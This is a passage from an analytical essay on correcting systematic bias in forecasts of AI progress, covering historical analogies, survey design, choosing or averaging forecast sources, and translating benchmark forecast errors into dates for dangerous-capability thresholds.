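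The models in these tests don't adjust for their errors unless someone re-estimates them, so surveys of human forecasters are a closer parallel to AI forecasting. In the 1970s, professional forecasters kept predicting too little inflation, and by the early 1980s economists had concluded that the forecasts were biased and therefore easy to improve. Croushore (2008), in *An Evaluation of Inflation Forecasts from Surveys Using Real-Time Data*, tested whether anyone could have improved them at the time. At each date, he estimated the bias from errors already known and added it to the next forecast.

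Every re-estimated correction tested made forecasts less accurate, though most of the differences could be due to chance. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the typical error from 1978 to 2006 was 1.08 percentage points without correction. Correcting by the average of all errors since 1971 raised it to 1.44. Using only the last five years of errors, which is closer to a running correction, raised it to 1.24. Correcting only when a ten-year window showed statistically significant bias raised it to 1.12. A second survey showed the same pattern.

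The reason was that forecasters, who had underestimated inflation in the 1970s, were slow to lower their forecasts in the early 1980s and began to overestimate it. Someone who had just discovered the 1970s bias would have raised forecasts that were already too high. Croushore found that periods of bias were so short that they were nearly over by the time anyone could identify them.

A newer paper, *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time* (Croushore, 2026), had slightly better results. Correcting the survey every quarter again made it less accurate, by 12% with five years of past errors and 22% with ten. But adding only half of the estimated bias, and only when a test designed for unstable biases detected one, reduced the typical error by 2% to 6% with ten-year windows, depending on how the calculation handled revisions to the inflation data. None of these gains was statistically significant.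 Croushore describes a cycle in which forecasters do well, get worse when the economy changes, then respond to their errors and improve. A correction based on the bad years tends to arrive just as forecasters improve.

The bias doesn't always disappear. Eva and Winkler's exception was interest rates, where the bias lasted for decades even though forecasters could see it in their own records. So a correction can keep working when forecasters could learn from their errors but don't, though it is hard to know beforehand whether they will.

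Forecasters may also be able to measure the bias without waiting for outcomes. Ludvigson's *Bias Tracker* publishes regularly updated forecasts of US inflation and growth from a neural network and treats them as an unbiased benchmark for the survey forecasts. This removes the delay, but the estimate of bias is only as good as the network, which needs a long record to learn from.

### Construction

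Large building projects usually cost more than planned, and some governments correct for this by adding a percentage, called an uplift, to planners' estimates. In 2004, Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and the consultancy COWI drew up uplifts for the UK Department for Transport from the overruns of past projects. For rail, they recommended adding 40% to leave a 50% chance of an overrun, or 57% to reduce that chance to 20%. UK Treasury guidance from the same period set uplifts for other kinds of project and let planners reduce them as they showed they were managing the causes of overruns.

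Planners who know the uplift in advance may lower their estimates to offset it. A planner who thinks a railway will cost £100 million, but fears that a higher figure would get the project rejected, can submit £71 million, which a 40% uplift brings back to about £100 million. The planner can also argue for a smaller uplift by listing risks the team has already dealt with. And if the uplifted figure becomes the budget, the builders have less reason to keep costs below it, so costs may rise to that level.

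Finding out how much of this happens would take many years, because a railway may need a decade to go from first estimate to final bill. Overruns could shrink because of better planning rather than the uplift, or persist because planners lowered their estimates to cancel the uplift out. An evaluator couldn't tell which explanation was right from the final costs alone, and would also need to know what planners would have submitted without the uplift.

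Unlike planners who game the uplift, AI forecasters usually want a good score, so they have no reason to submit a number that is too low. But they may have already raised their forecasts because of past misses, in which case the uplift pushes the forecasts too high. This error is in the opposite direction from the one caused by gaming, but both make the old average error a poor guide.

### When corrections lasted

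The correction lasted where three conditions held: forecasts resolved often and quickly, the bias persisted longer than it took to measure, and the forecasters didn't respond to being corrected.

| Forecasts | New errors | Wait for each error | Behavior of the bias | Forecasters respond? | Result of correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US temperatures | Daily | Up to 11 days | Often lasts for weeks | No | Better, with small weights |
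| US inflation surveys | Quarterly | About a year | Comes and goes over years | Yes | Usually worse |
| UK rail costs | One per project | Often a decade | Hard to observe | Planners can | Hard to tell |
| AI benchmark surveys | About yearly | Months to years | Changed within a year or two | Yes | Too few rounds to tell |

AI forecasting does badly on all four conditions. The shortage of rounds is the easiest to quantify. With a weight of 0.05, which suits daily temperatures, a correction updated by annual surveys would take 14 years to absorb half of a change in bias. With a weight of 0.5 it would take one year, but the correction would be about as noisy as an average of three errors.

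About three rounds of roughly one-year forecasts are well documented: those made in 2021 and 2022 for the following June, and the AI Digest survey for 2025. Their average errors on the language benchmarks were +1.20, +0.33 and +0.27 in log-odds. The second figure combines Metaculus's forecast of MATH with Hypermind's forecast of MMLU. Starting from zero with *a* = 0.5, the rule gives a correction of +0.60 after the first round and +0.47 after the second. Applying +0.47 to the four percentage-scored benchmarks in the 2025 survey reduces the average miss from 10.1 points to 8.5, whereas the fixed shift of +1.20 raised it to 14.2.

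This result is mildly encouraging and doesn't depend much on the weight. The average miss is 9.3 points with *a* = 0.1 and 8.9 with *a* = 1. But the test covers only four questions, and different people forecast in each round. The gains on Cybench and OSWorld only just outweigh the losses on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, so a different mix of benchmarks could easily have reversed the result.

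Benchmarks also saturate before forecasters can build up a long record of errors. The best MATH score rose from about 7% to 97% in four years, which allows at most four annual rounds of forecasts. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 87% in less than two years, though the later score is on a revised version. Once scores are near the maximum, errors in percentage points have to be small, so a running correction would shrink as if the bias had gone. When a new test replaces the old one, forecasters can't rerun their past forecasts on it the way meteorologists rerun a weather model on past dates. They have to apply the correction from the old test and assume that the bias carries over too.

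One-year forecasts give fairly quick feedback, because an annual survey can open just after the previous year's forecasts resolve. The error in a five-year forecast can't be measured until five years later, and it reflects how people reasoned when they made the forecast. Researchers could use one-year errors to correct five-year forecasts, but the biases at the two horizons may differ, especially if people expect an abrupt slowdown after the first year, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did.

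AI forecasters clearly respond to their past errors, at least after a famous miss. A running correction can account for this without anyone measuring the response, because the correction shrinks as the errors shrink, but it does so with a delay. If forecasters removed their whole bias at once, a correction with *a* = 0.5 would still apply the full old amount in the first round afterward and half of it in the next.

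### A workable design

A survey organizer can reduce the delay by asking forecasters whether they have already adjusted for past errors. Each person would first give a median and a range, then say whether they had raised or lowered their answer because earlier forecasts were wrong and, if so, what it would have been otherwise. The organizer would then have each person's answer with and without their own adjustment.

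Suppose someone forecasts 60% and says the forecast would have been 52% without an adjustment for past misses. If earlier unadjusted forecasts were 10 points too low on average, the corrected forecast is 62%. Adding the 10 points to 60% would give 70%, which counts the forecaster's own 8-point adjustment twice. The organizer should keep separate running corrections for adjusted and unadjusted forecasts, and apply each only to its own kind. If forecasters adjust well on their own, the correction for their adjusted forecasts will settle near zero.

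Many people won't know how much they have already adjusted for past underestimation, and some will make up a number. A partial check is to collect their forecasts, show them the record of past errors, and then let them revise. The revision directly measures their response to the record, but it misses any adjustment they had already made because of what they read elsewhere.

A survey's organizer should score forecasters on their own final forecasts and publish the corrected ones only after the survey closes. If prizes depended on the corrected forecasts, anyone who could guess the correction would do best by submitting a number that offset it.

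The rule has to be public before the first forecast comes in, so that nobody can choose it to fit the results. It should specify at least:

- which questions count, and in what unit. Log-odds suit benchmarks with percentage scores, while time horizons need their own record, perhaps in doublings.
- the weight and the starting value. Zero is a sensible start for a new group of forecasters.
- how to combine questions, for example by averaging all the errors in a round before updating.
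- the largest error that can count. Glahn capped temperature errors at 20°F to 40°F, depending on the range, so that one faulty reading couldn't ruin the correction.
- what happens when a benchmark ends. Glahn suggests treating long gaps in a station's reports as errors of zero, so that the correction gradually fades.

Capping each error at 1 would have mattered in 2022. Minerva came out on the last day that counted, and with *a* = 0.5, a release one day later would have changed the first correction by 0.65 in log-odds. The cap reduces that difference to 0.42. This is still a lot for one day, but a lower cap would also discard more of the error from real surprises.

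The organizer should publish both the corrected and the uncorrected medians every year and compare their errors. The average error from a round like the 2025 survey has a standard error of about 0.34 in log-odds, so distinguishing a bias of 0.3 from zero at two standard errors would take six rounds if the errors were independent. An annual survey that started now would reach six rounds in the early 2030s. Adding questions to each round would shorten the wait only if they covered sufficiently different tasks.

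## Choosing a less biased source of forecasts

A planner can use a less biased source instead of correcting a biased forecast. This avoids having to estimate how large the bias was or whether it has changed. But the planner has to know which source is less biased, and a good record may come from luck or from questions unlike the new one. The main candidates are superforecasters, AI experts, AI developers' own staff, simple rules such as trend extrapolation, and AI systems that make forecasts.

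### Superforecasters and AI experts

In the 2022 tournament, experts seemed to do better than superforecasters on AI, giving the results that occurred about two and a half times as much probability, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile.

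A source can be accurate overall and still be biased on one subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. A planner therefore has to look at each source's record on AI, which is much shorter than its overall record.

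In 2023, Steinhardt ranked five sources by their forecasts for only two AI benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. He put Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally the Hypermind forecasters. The tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, so Steinhardt couldn't yet compare its participants' forecasts with an outcome. He instead compared them with Metaculus's newest forecast for 2024, a method that favored Metaculus.

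Steinhardt's forecast of the 2024 MATH score was better than the experts' because he gave more probability to a very high score. His 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. The two medians were nearly the same, at 80.7% for him and 80% for the experts, so his advantage had little to do with bias. A planner who needed only a median would have gained little by switching from the experts to him.

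How people ask for a forecast may matter as much as whom they ask. In 2022, Steinhardt thought experts underestimated progress even more than the Hypermind forecasters did, but a year later he thought experts underestimated it less than those forecasters did. He suspected that differences in effort explained much of the change. His earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while the tournament's experts wrote down numbers and had some money at stake.

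Large surveys of experts have other weaknesses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists framing, selection and anchoring, and notes that the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. The experts may have learned from events, or they may just have kept to an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, since 2047 was 24 years off.

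### Simple rules as a baseline

Individual experts and superforecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

A rule that always predicts no change can win such a contest and still be useless for AI. Suppose 34 questions concern slow-moving quantities and four concern AI. On the slow-moving quantities, the rule misses by 1 unit on average and people miss by 3, because they expect too much change. On the AI questions, the rule misses by 10 units on average and people miss by 6. Over all 38 questions, the rule misses by an average of 1.9 units and people by 3.3, so the rule wins easily despite being much worse on AI.

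In the AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025, the rule of repeating the starting scores would have missed by an average of 40 points on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath, while the median forecasts missed by 10. Repeating the higher scores that OpenAI reported for o3 would still have missed by an average of 30 points. A record score can't fall, so a forecast of no change is too low by the full amount of progress.

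Trend extrapolation is a much stronger competitor. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts made them about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals, yet even those medians showed only weak signs of beating the no-change rule and none of beating the trend. On AI questions, the trend's record is mixed:

| Quantity | Continuing the trend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 50.3% |
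| MATH, June 2023 | 85% | 69.6% |
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | up to $19 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, end of 2026 | 169 | 174 by November |

The first MATH forecast equals the old record because the best score hadn't changed since the test came out in March 2021. A year later, the trend included Minerva's jump, and the forecast was too high. The revenue forecast assumes that sales would triple from $6.4 billion, the top of the range that many survey respondents had in mind. Three of the four extrapolations were too low, so extrapolating the trend is biased too. Its error was modest only on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

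Forecasting rules have a practical advantage over people. Anyone can rerun a rule on past dates and measure its errors in an afternoon, over decades if the data go back that far, without having to ask whether its forecasts already include a correction for past misses. But the person running the rule still chooses where the trend starts, and someone who knows the outcome can easily pick the start date that gives the better forecast. For METR's time horizons, starting in 2019 gives a doubling time of about seven months, while starting in 2024 gives about four.

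A trend can also predict benchmark results accurately and still be badly wrong about ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated values were 33 times the horizon that OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times Google's. Internal tasks are messier than METR's, so the figures don't measure quite the same thing. But a planner who used the benchmark trend to forecast when AI will do a month of real research would predict a date that is much too early.

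### Whether rankings last

The title of superforecaster is useful in geopolitics because accuracy there persists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing survey, points out that superforecasters stayed accurate from year to year. On AI, the order of the groups has been less stable. In 2022, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on every AI question scored so far. Two of the panel's questions from early 2026 had the opposite order:

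| Milestone | Superforecasters | Experts | Public | Trend extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 | 2026 or 2027 |
| AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 | late 2026 to late 2027 |

The panel's question about ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, was part of its fifth wave, which the institute published in February 2026. People who extrapolated trends had long expected AI to pass the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that, before the panel answered, the statistician Nate Silver had said this would take 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two. By July 2026, several AI systems were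 roughly level with the superforecasters' score, which is slightly less than the question required. Trend extrapolation was therefore the closest forecast, followed by the superforecasters' and then the experts'.

The dates for software tasks come from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey wave, except for the trend dates, which are extrapolations. Task length reaches 8 hours in September 2027 if it doubles every seven months from the survey's 1.5 hours, or in October 2026 if it doubles every four months from Mythos's 3.1 hours. Both dates are earlier than any group's median forecast.

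These two questions don't establish that superforecasters have become the better source. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in the panel's fourth wave, a few months earlier, the experts still expected more progress than the superforecasters wherever the groups clearly differed. The median expert expected 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by the end of 2030, and a model reached that shortly after the survey closed. A quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030. The least biased forecasters on this question may therefore have belonged to the group that was more biased on average.

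General opinions about AI are no better for choosing forecasters. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the rest. According to Epoch AI, their average accuracy score was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for people who expected it later. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so a person's timeline is almost no help in predicting how well they will forecast next year's scores.

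It is also hard to choose long-range forecasters by their short-range accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of existential risk by 2100. A better test of medium-range forecasts will come in 2030, when a tournament question resolves on whether Nick Bostrom has declared that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

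### Staff of AI developers

People who work for AI developers see new models months before the public does. But they have reasons to want progress to look fast, such as raising money and recruiting, and sometimes reasons to play it down, such as avoiding regulation. Many also can't use what they know in a public forecast without breaking a confidentiality agreement. The MMLU forecast lacked input from the participant who was probably the best-informed person available, because he stayed out of the question after learning GPT-4's score.

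*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd's own March 2025 forecasts for the end of 2026 were also too low. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a good forecast would have been six to 18 months.

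That adjustment is less precise than it sounds, since it multiplies the waiting time by anything from one to three. If a company leader expects an event in three years, the adjusted forecast is three to nine years, assuming the adjustment works for forecasts that far ahead. Company leaders also make many loose statements, and a reviewer has to decide which ones count as forecasts.

Employees in general don't seem to share their leaders' views. The Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic difference between industry professionals and the other experts on its panel, and the panel predicted much slower progress than company leaders did. Asking more people from industry may therefore change the forecast very little unless they can use their inside knowledge.

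### AI forecasters

AI systems might avoid some human weaknesses, such as reading too little of the news, and they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. ForecastBench scores their forecasts on questions generated automatically from data series, such as share prices, and on questions from public forecasting sites about events such as elections.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced the results in July 2026. The best system, from the startup Cassi AI, searches for current information and then combines several language models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from forecasting sites. Its overall comparison with superforecasters had a *p*-value of 0.41, which gives no real evidence of a difference. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the *p*-value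 was between 0.14 and 0.16. A high *p*-value doesn't prove equal skill, and the institute noted that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions, and the adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly in *Not So Fast*. The company complains that the human score comes from individuals who worked mostly alone in July 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. It also argues that some of the questions from forecasting sites, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data. Finally, it points out that forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model was shown,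 so an AI system can score well by copying a human crowd.

Superforecasters on the institute's panel had raised similar doubts before the event. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many who predicted an early AI win thought it would mean little. One expected some system to beat the human score by luck because so many would try. If 20 systems each had an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The superforecasters' early median of 2028 may therefore reflect their doubts about the test as much as their expectations of AI.

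A reader of the institute's earlier post pointed out that the comparison also favors the humans, because it sets one AI model's forecast against the median of many superforecasters, and taking a median makes human forecasts much more accurate. The most useful reply to Good Judgment, though, comes from a contest with current human forecasts. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus, whose professional forecasters had been well ahead of AI systems. By spring 2026 that lead had nearly disappeared, according to *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). The best AI systems, working as a team, had trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they trailed by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. The summer gap was far too small to be statistically significant, although four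 of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) also withdrew an earlier judgment that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company, so this opinion isn't neutral, but it agrees with the Metaculus results. AI systems seem about as good as strong human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. But capability thresholds may be years away, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean toward the shortest time horizons.

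### AI systems on questions about AI

Skill at forecasting elections and share prices may not carry over to AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI every year. Alexander gives the example of summer 2026, when both groups gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Even with perfect calibration, one in twenty such events would happen, so a single miss proves little, but it does suggest that replacing people with AI systems wouldn't have helped here. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to doubt that forecasts of AI have any special problem.

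AI systems that learn from human writing and read human forecasts before answering may adopt the human bias. They may also be weak at conditional questions, which planners often need answered, such as when AI will reach a threshold if spending keeps growing. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year ago, and that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones.

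*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja et al., 2026) reports a more controlled test, using single experiments. AI models proposed 288 changes to machine-learning programs, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the effect of each change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions shared 49% of their variance with the outcomes (*R*²).

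Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of the changes. When a change moved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. This differs from the human tendency to underestimate progress, because the models underestimated harmful changes as well as helpful ones and showed almost no overall tendency to predict scores that were too low.

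The result also depends on whether one looks at the average prediction for a given outcome or the average outcome for a given prediction. Large outcomes usually involve some luck that nobody could have predicted, so even perfectly calibrated forecasts of them look too small afterward. A forecaster deciding on a correction knows the prediction but not the outcome, and so needs the average outcome for a given prediction. With a straight-line fit, the slope of outcomes against predictions is *R*² divided by the slope of predictions against outcomes. For Opus 5.5 this is 0.49/0.61, or 0.80, so when it predicted a change of 1 standard deviation, the actual change averaged only about 0.8. For the other four models the slope is between 0.62 and 0.72. Because all five slopes are below 1, a forecaster should shrink these predictions rather than enlarge them.

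Forecasts of AI benchmarks have the same problem. Anyone who mostly studies benchmarks on which scores jumped, such as MATH, will find that forecasts were too low, even if the forecasters had no bias.

### The luck of the best of ten

Choosing the source with the best record makes its past bias look smaller than it really is. Suppose ten sources all forecast 10 points too low on average, and each has a random error of 12 points on every question. After four questions, a source's average error has a standard error of 12/√4, or 6 points. The lowest of ten independent values from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below their mean, so the best-looking source will seem to have a bias of

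10 − 1.54 × 6 ≈ 0.8 points

A planner would conclude that this source was practically unbiased, but its next forecast would be 10 points too low on average, like the other sources' forecasts. Reducing the effect of luck to 2 points would take about 85 questions per source.

Real sources face many of the same surprises, which affect all their records alike. If these shared surprises accounted for half of the variance in each source's errors, the best of ten sources would appear to have a bias of about 3.5 points, still only a third of the true figure.

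The more candidates there are, the more luck can inflate the best record. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to find the most accurate members of its panel and see what they believe about other topics. Among 264 equally skilled people, luck alone would make the best record about 2.8 standard deviations better than average. The institute can reduce this effect by choosing people on one set of questions and judging them on another, and by taking the best tenth of the panel instead of the single best person.

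A forecaster's accuracy in one year does not guarantee accuracy in the next. Ajeya Cotra came third of 421 in the survey for 2025, but her next forecasts for software tasks soon looked too low. Even so, extending the long-run trend, as Planned Obsolescence describes it, would have given an even lower forecast.

### Picking one source or averaging several

Averaging forecasts from several sources avoids relying on one source's track record. In the 2022 tournament, combining many people's forecasts also improved accuracy far more than choosing the best group would have. But averaging removes bias only if the sources err in different directions. In a hypothetical example, experts' forecasts are 6 points too low, superforecasters' are 10 points too low and developers' are 6 points too high. Each group also has a random error of 12 points, with a correlation of 0.5 between groups.

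| Source | Average error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | +6 | 13.4 |
| Superforecasters alone | +10 | 15.6 |
| Experts and superforecasters | +8 | 13.1 |
| Experts and developers | 0 | 10.4 |
| All three | +3.3 | 10.3 |

Adding the superforecasters' forecasts to the experts' barely helps because both are too low. Adding the developers' forecasts helps a lot, even though they are no better than the experts', because they are too high and the biases cancel. A planner should therefore consider how the sources' biases differ as well as how accurate each source is.

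Unequal weights can improve on a plain average. For two sources, let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be their average squared errors and *m*₁₂ the average product of their errors. The best weight on the first source is

*w* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁₂)/(*m*₁ + *m*₂ − 2*m*₁₂)

For the experts and superforecasters above, this gives the experts 70% of the weight. The typical miss is 12.9 points, compared with 13.1 for equal weights, so the gain is only 0.2 points even when the planner knows all three quantities exactly. If the planner has to estimate those quantities from a few rounds of past forecasts, the estimation error would probably add more than 0.2 points to the typical miss, so equal weights are safer.

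Equal weights make less sense when some sources are clearly much worse than others and there are enough questions to tell. In the summer Metaculus contest, the team of the ten best AI systems trailed the professionals by 0.26 points, while a team of all 274 systems trailed by 12.08. Part of that difference would be luck if the contest used the same questions to choose the ten and to score them, but many weak systems can clearly lower an average. Leaving out the public's forecasts of AI also seems reasonable, because the public was the least accurate group in 2022 and has given the latest dates on the panel since.

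Averaging two forecasts can cancel their biases only while they err in opposite directions. The AI Futures Project's scenario predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, so averaging it with forecasts of slower progress would have helped that year. By spring 2026, the project was reporting that agentic coding had progressed faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Its newer forecasts then erred in the same direction as the panel's, so averaging the two could no longer cancel the bias.

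Experts and superforecasters now often give similar forecasts, so choosing one group over the other, or averaging them, makes little difference. In the May and June 2026 forecasts covered by the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Such agreement can mean that both groups are right, or that they read the same evidence and share the same bias.

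In one study of biological risk, experts and generalists both underestimated AI progress. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median respondent thought that AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. The researchers then gave the test to virologists for comparison and found that existing models already outperformed them. Testing the models exposed the error, which weighting the two groups differently would have done little to reveal.

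## Applying a correction to dangerous capability thresholds

Safety planners need to know when AI will reach a capability threshold, but most of the measured bias is in forecasts of test scores. Getting from a biased score forecast to a corrected threshold date takes four steps:

1. Add the past bias on a benchmark to a new forecast of that benchmark. This assumes that forecasters still make the same error.
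2. Choose the score at which a model would cross the threshold. This assumes that the test measures the dangerous ability and that somebody knows the right score.
3. Convert the score error into time, using the rate at which scores rise. This assumes that the rate will hold until the threshold.
4. Move the forecast date by that much. This assumes that the developer will announce the threshold when its model reaches it.

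### From points to months

If forecasts have been *e* points too low on average and scores rise by *r* points a year, the forecast date is too late by *e*/*r* years. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 200 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, forecasters expect the index to reach it in January 2029, and their forecasts of the index have been 7 points too low. The index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, a 7-point rise takes half a year, so the corrected date is July 2028.

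The table repeats this calculation with the slower rate of non-reasoning models and with the rate in 2026 so far. The last column continues each rate from the 174 points of November 2026, without using the forecast.

| Points a year | Correction | Corrected date | Date from continuing the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 months | November 2027 | March 2031 |
| 14 | 6 months | July 2028 | September 2028 |
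| 24 | 3.5 months | September 2028 | December 2027 |

The slowest rate gives the largest correction, so a planner who thought AI was progressing slowly would bring the date forward the most. The first corrected date is also impossible under its own assumptions, because an index rising by 6 points a year would only be at about 180 in November 2027. The two methods roughly agree only at 14 points a year, close to the pace the original forecast implied. Planners should therefore check whether the index could reach the threshold by the corrected date at the rate they used.

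Converting a past forecast error into time by dividing it by the rate of progress works if forecasts are too low by the same amount at every range, as they would be if forecasters started from an outdated score. It works badly if forecasters underestimate the rate of progress, because that error grows the further ahead they forecast. Suppose they expect 10 points a year, the true rate is 15, and the threshold is 30 points away. They will predict three years when it takes two. Their one-year forecast will be 5 points too low, which converts to four months at the true rate, so the corrected date will still be eight months late. Recalculating the date with the true rate would fix this.

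On tests scored in percent, the calculation should use log-odds for both the error and the rate. The score on OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark, rose by 2.10 in log-odds during 2025, and the AI Digest survey's median forecast was 0.57 too low, so the forecast was about three months behind. The survey's 20-point miss on Cybench, the hacking benchmark, is equivalent to about six months.

### From doublings to months

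For time horizons, the number of doublings missed is log₂(outcome/forecast), and multiplying it by the doubling time gives the date error. If forecasters expected AI to complete two-hour hacking tasks by a certain date and it completed eight-hour tasks, they underestimated progress by two doublings.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has estimated the doubling time for hacking tasks at 80% success. Its estimate was 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Correcting a threshold forecast by two doublings would move it from the end of 2029 to August 2028 at the first rate (16 months earlier), or to March 2029 at the second (about nine months earlier).

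The doubling time affects the original forecast even more. Going from a two-hour to a 32-hour horizon takes four doublings, or 32 months at the slower rate and 19 at the faster one. That 13-month difference is larger than the nine-month correction at the faster rate.

A doubling time that looks well established can still fail to predict the next model's performance. AISI's February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, but the next two models AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat the trend by a wide margin. AISI presents the fitted curve as a description of past results, not a prediction, and warns that the evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

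Projecting a capability with one doubling time and converting the forecast error into months with another can overstate the error. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert forecast of the 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Mythos's horizon was 3.1 hours in May. If the horizon doubles every seven months from there, it will end the year at about 6.7 hours, which is one doubling, or seven months, above the forecast. If it doubles every four months, it will end the year at 12 hours, which is 1.8 doublings above the forecast, or again about seven months. The two errors match because AI passes 3.4 hours around the start of June on either trend. Combining the 12 hours from the fast trend with the seven-month doubling time from the slow one would give an error of almost 13 months.

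### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

People have occasionally forecast thresholds directly, which avoids the conversion. Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast, for each of four areas, whether OpenAI would report by the end of 2025 that a model had reached a higher pre-safeguard risk level.

| Risk area | Level asked about | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | Yes |
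| Model autonomy | Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | High | 30% | Yes, according to Epoch AI |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The first two levels rose soon after the survey closed in January. OpenAI's Deep Research reached Medium for cybersecurity and its o3-mini model reached Medium for autonomy, both before OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025.

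All three events happened, so the signed errors are +40, +35 and +70 percentage points, with an average of +48. This average is not a reliable estimate of bias, because every forecast below 100% has a positive error when the event happens, even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Adding 48 points to a new forecast of 60% would also give 108%, which is not a valid probability.

A better check is how often well-calibrated forecasters would see three such events in a row. If the events were independent, the chance would be 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.30, or about 12%. The events probably weren't independent, because the same general progress in AI pushed up all three levels. With the strongest possible dependence, the chance would be 30%. Neither figure is low enough to rule out bad luck.

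The outcomes are still weak evidence of bias. Suppose all three forecasts were too low by 1 in log-odds, so the right probabilities were 80%, 83% and 54%. The chance of all three events happening would then be 36%, about three times as high as without bias. Someone who had thought bias and no bias equally likely should now give bias about a 75% chance. Excluding the biological question, whose outcome is disputed, lowers the ratio to 1.7 and the chance of bias to 63%.

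Measuring the bias with any precision would require many more questions. If forecasts near 50% were 15 points too low, it would take about 44 independent questions for the average error to be two standard errors above zero. OpenAI's new framework has only three risk categories.

Ajeya Cotra's answers to the same survey suggest that benchmark errors may not carry over to thresholds. In Planned Obsolescence, she judged that her forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels were fine, although she had expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark. If she had applied a correction for her benchmark error to the risk levels, she would have lowered her forecasts for levels that then went up.

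### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

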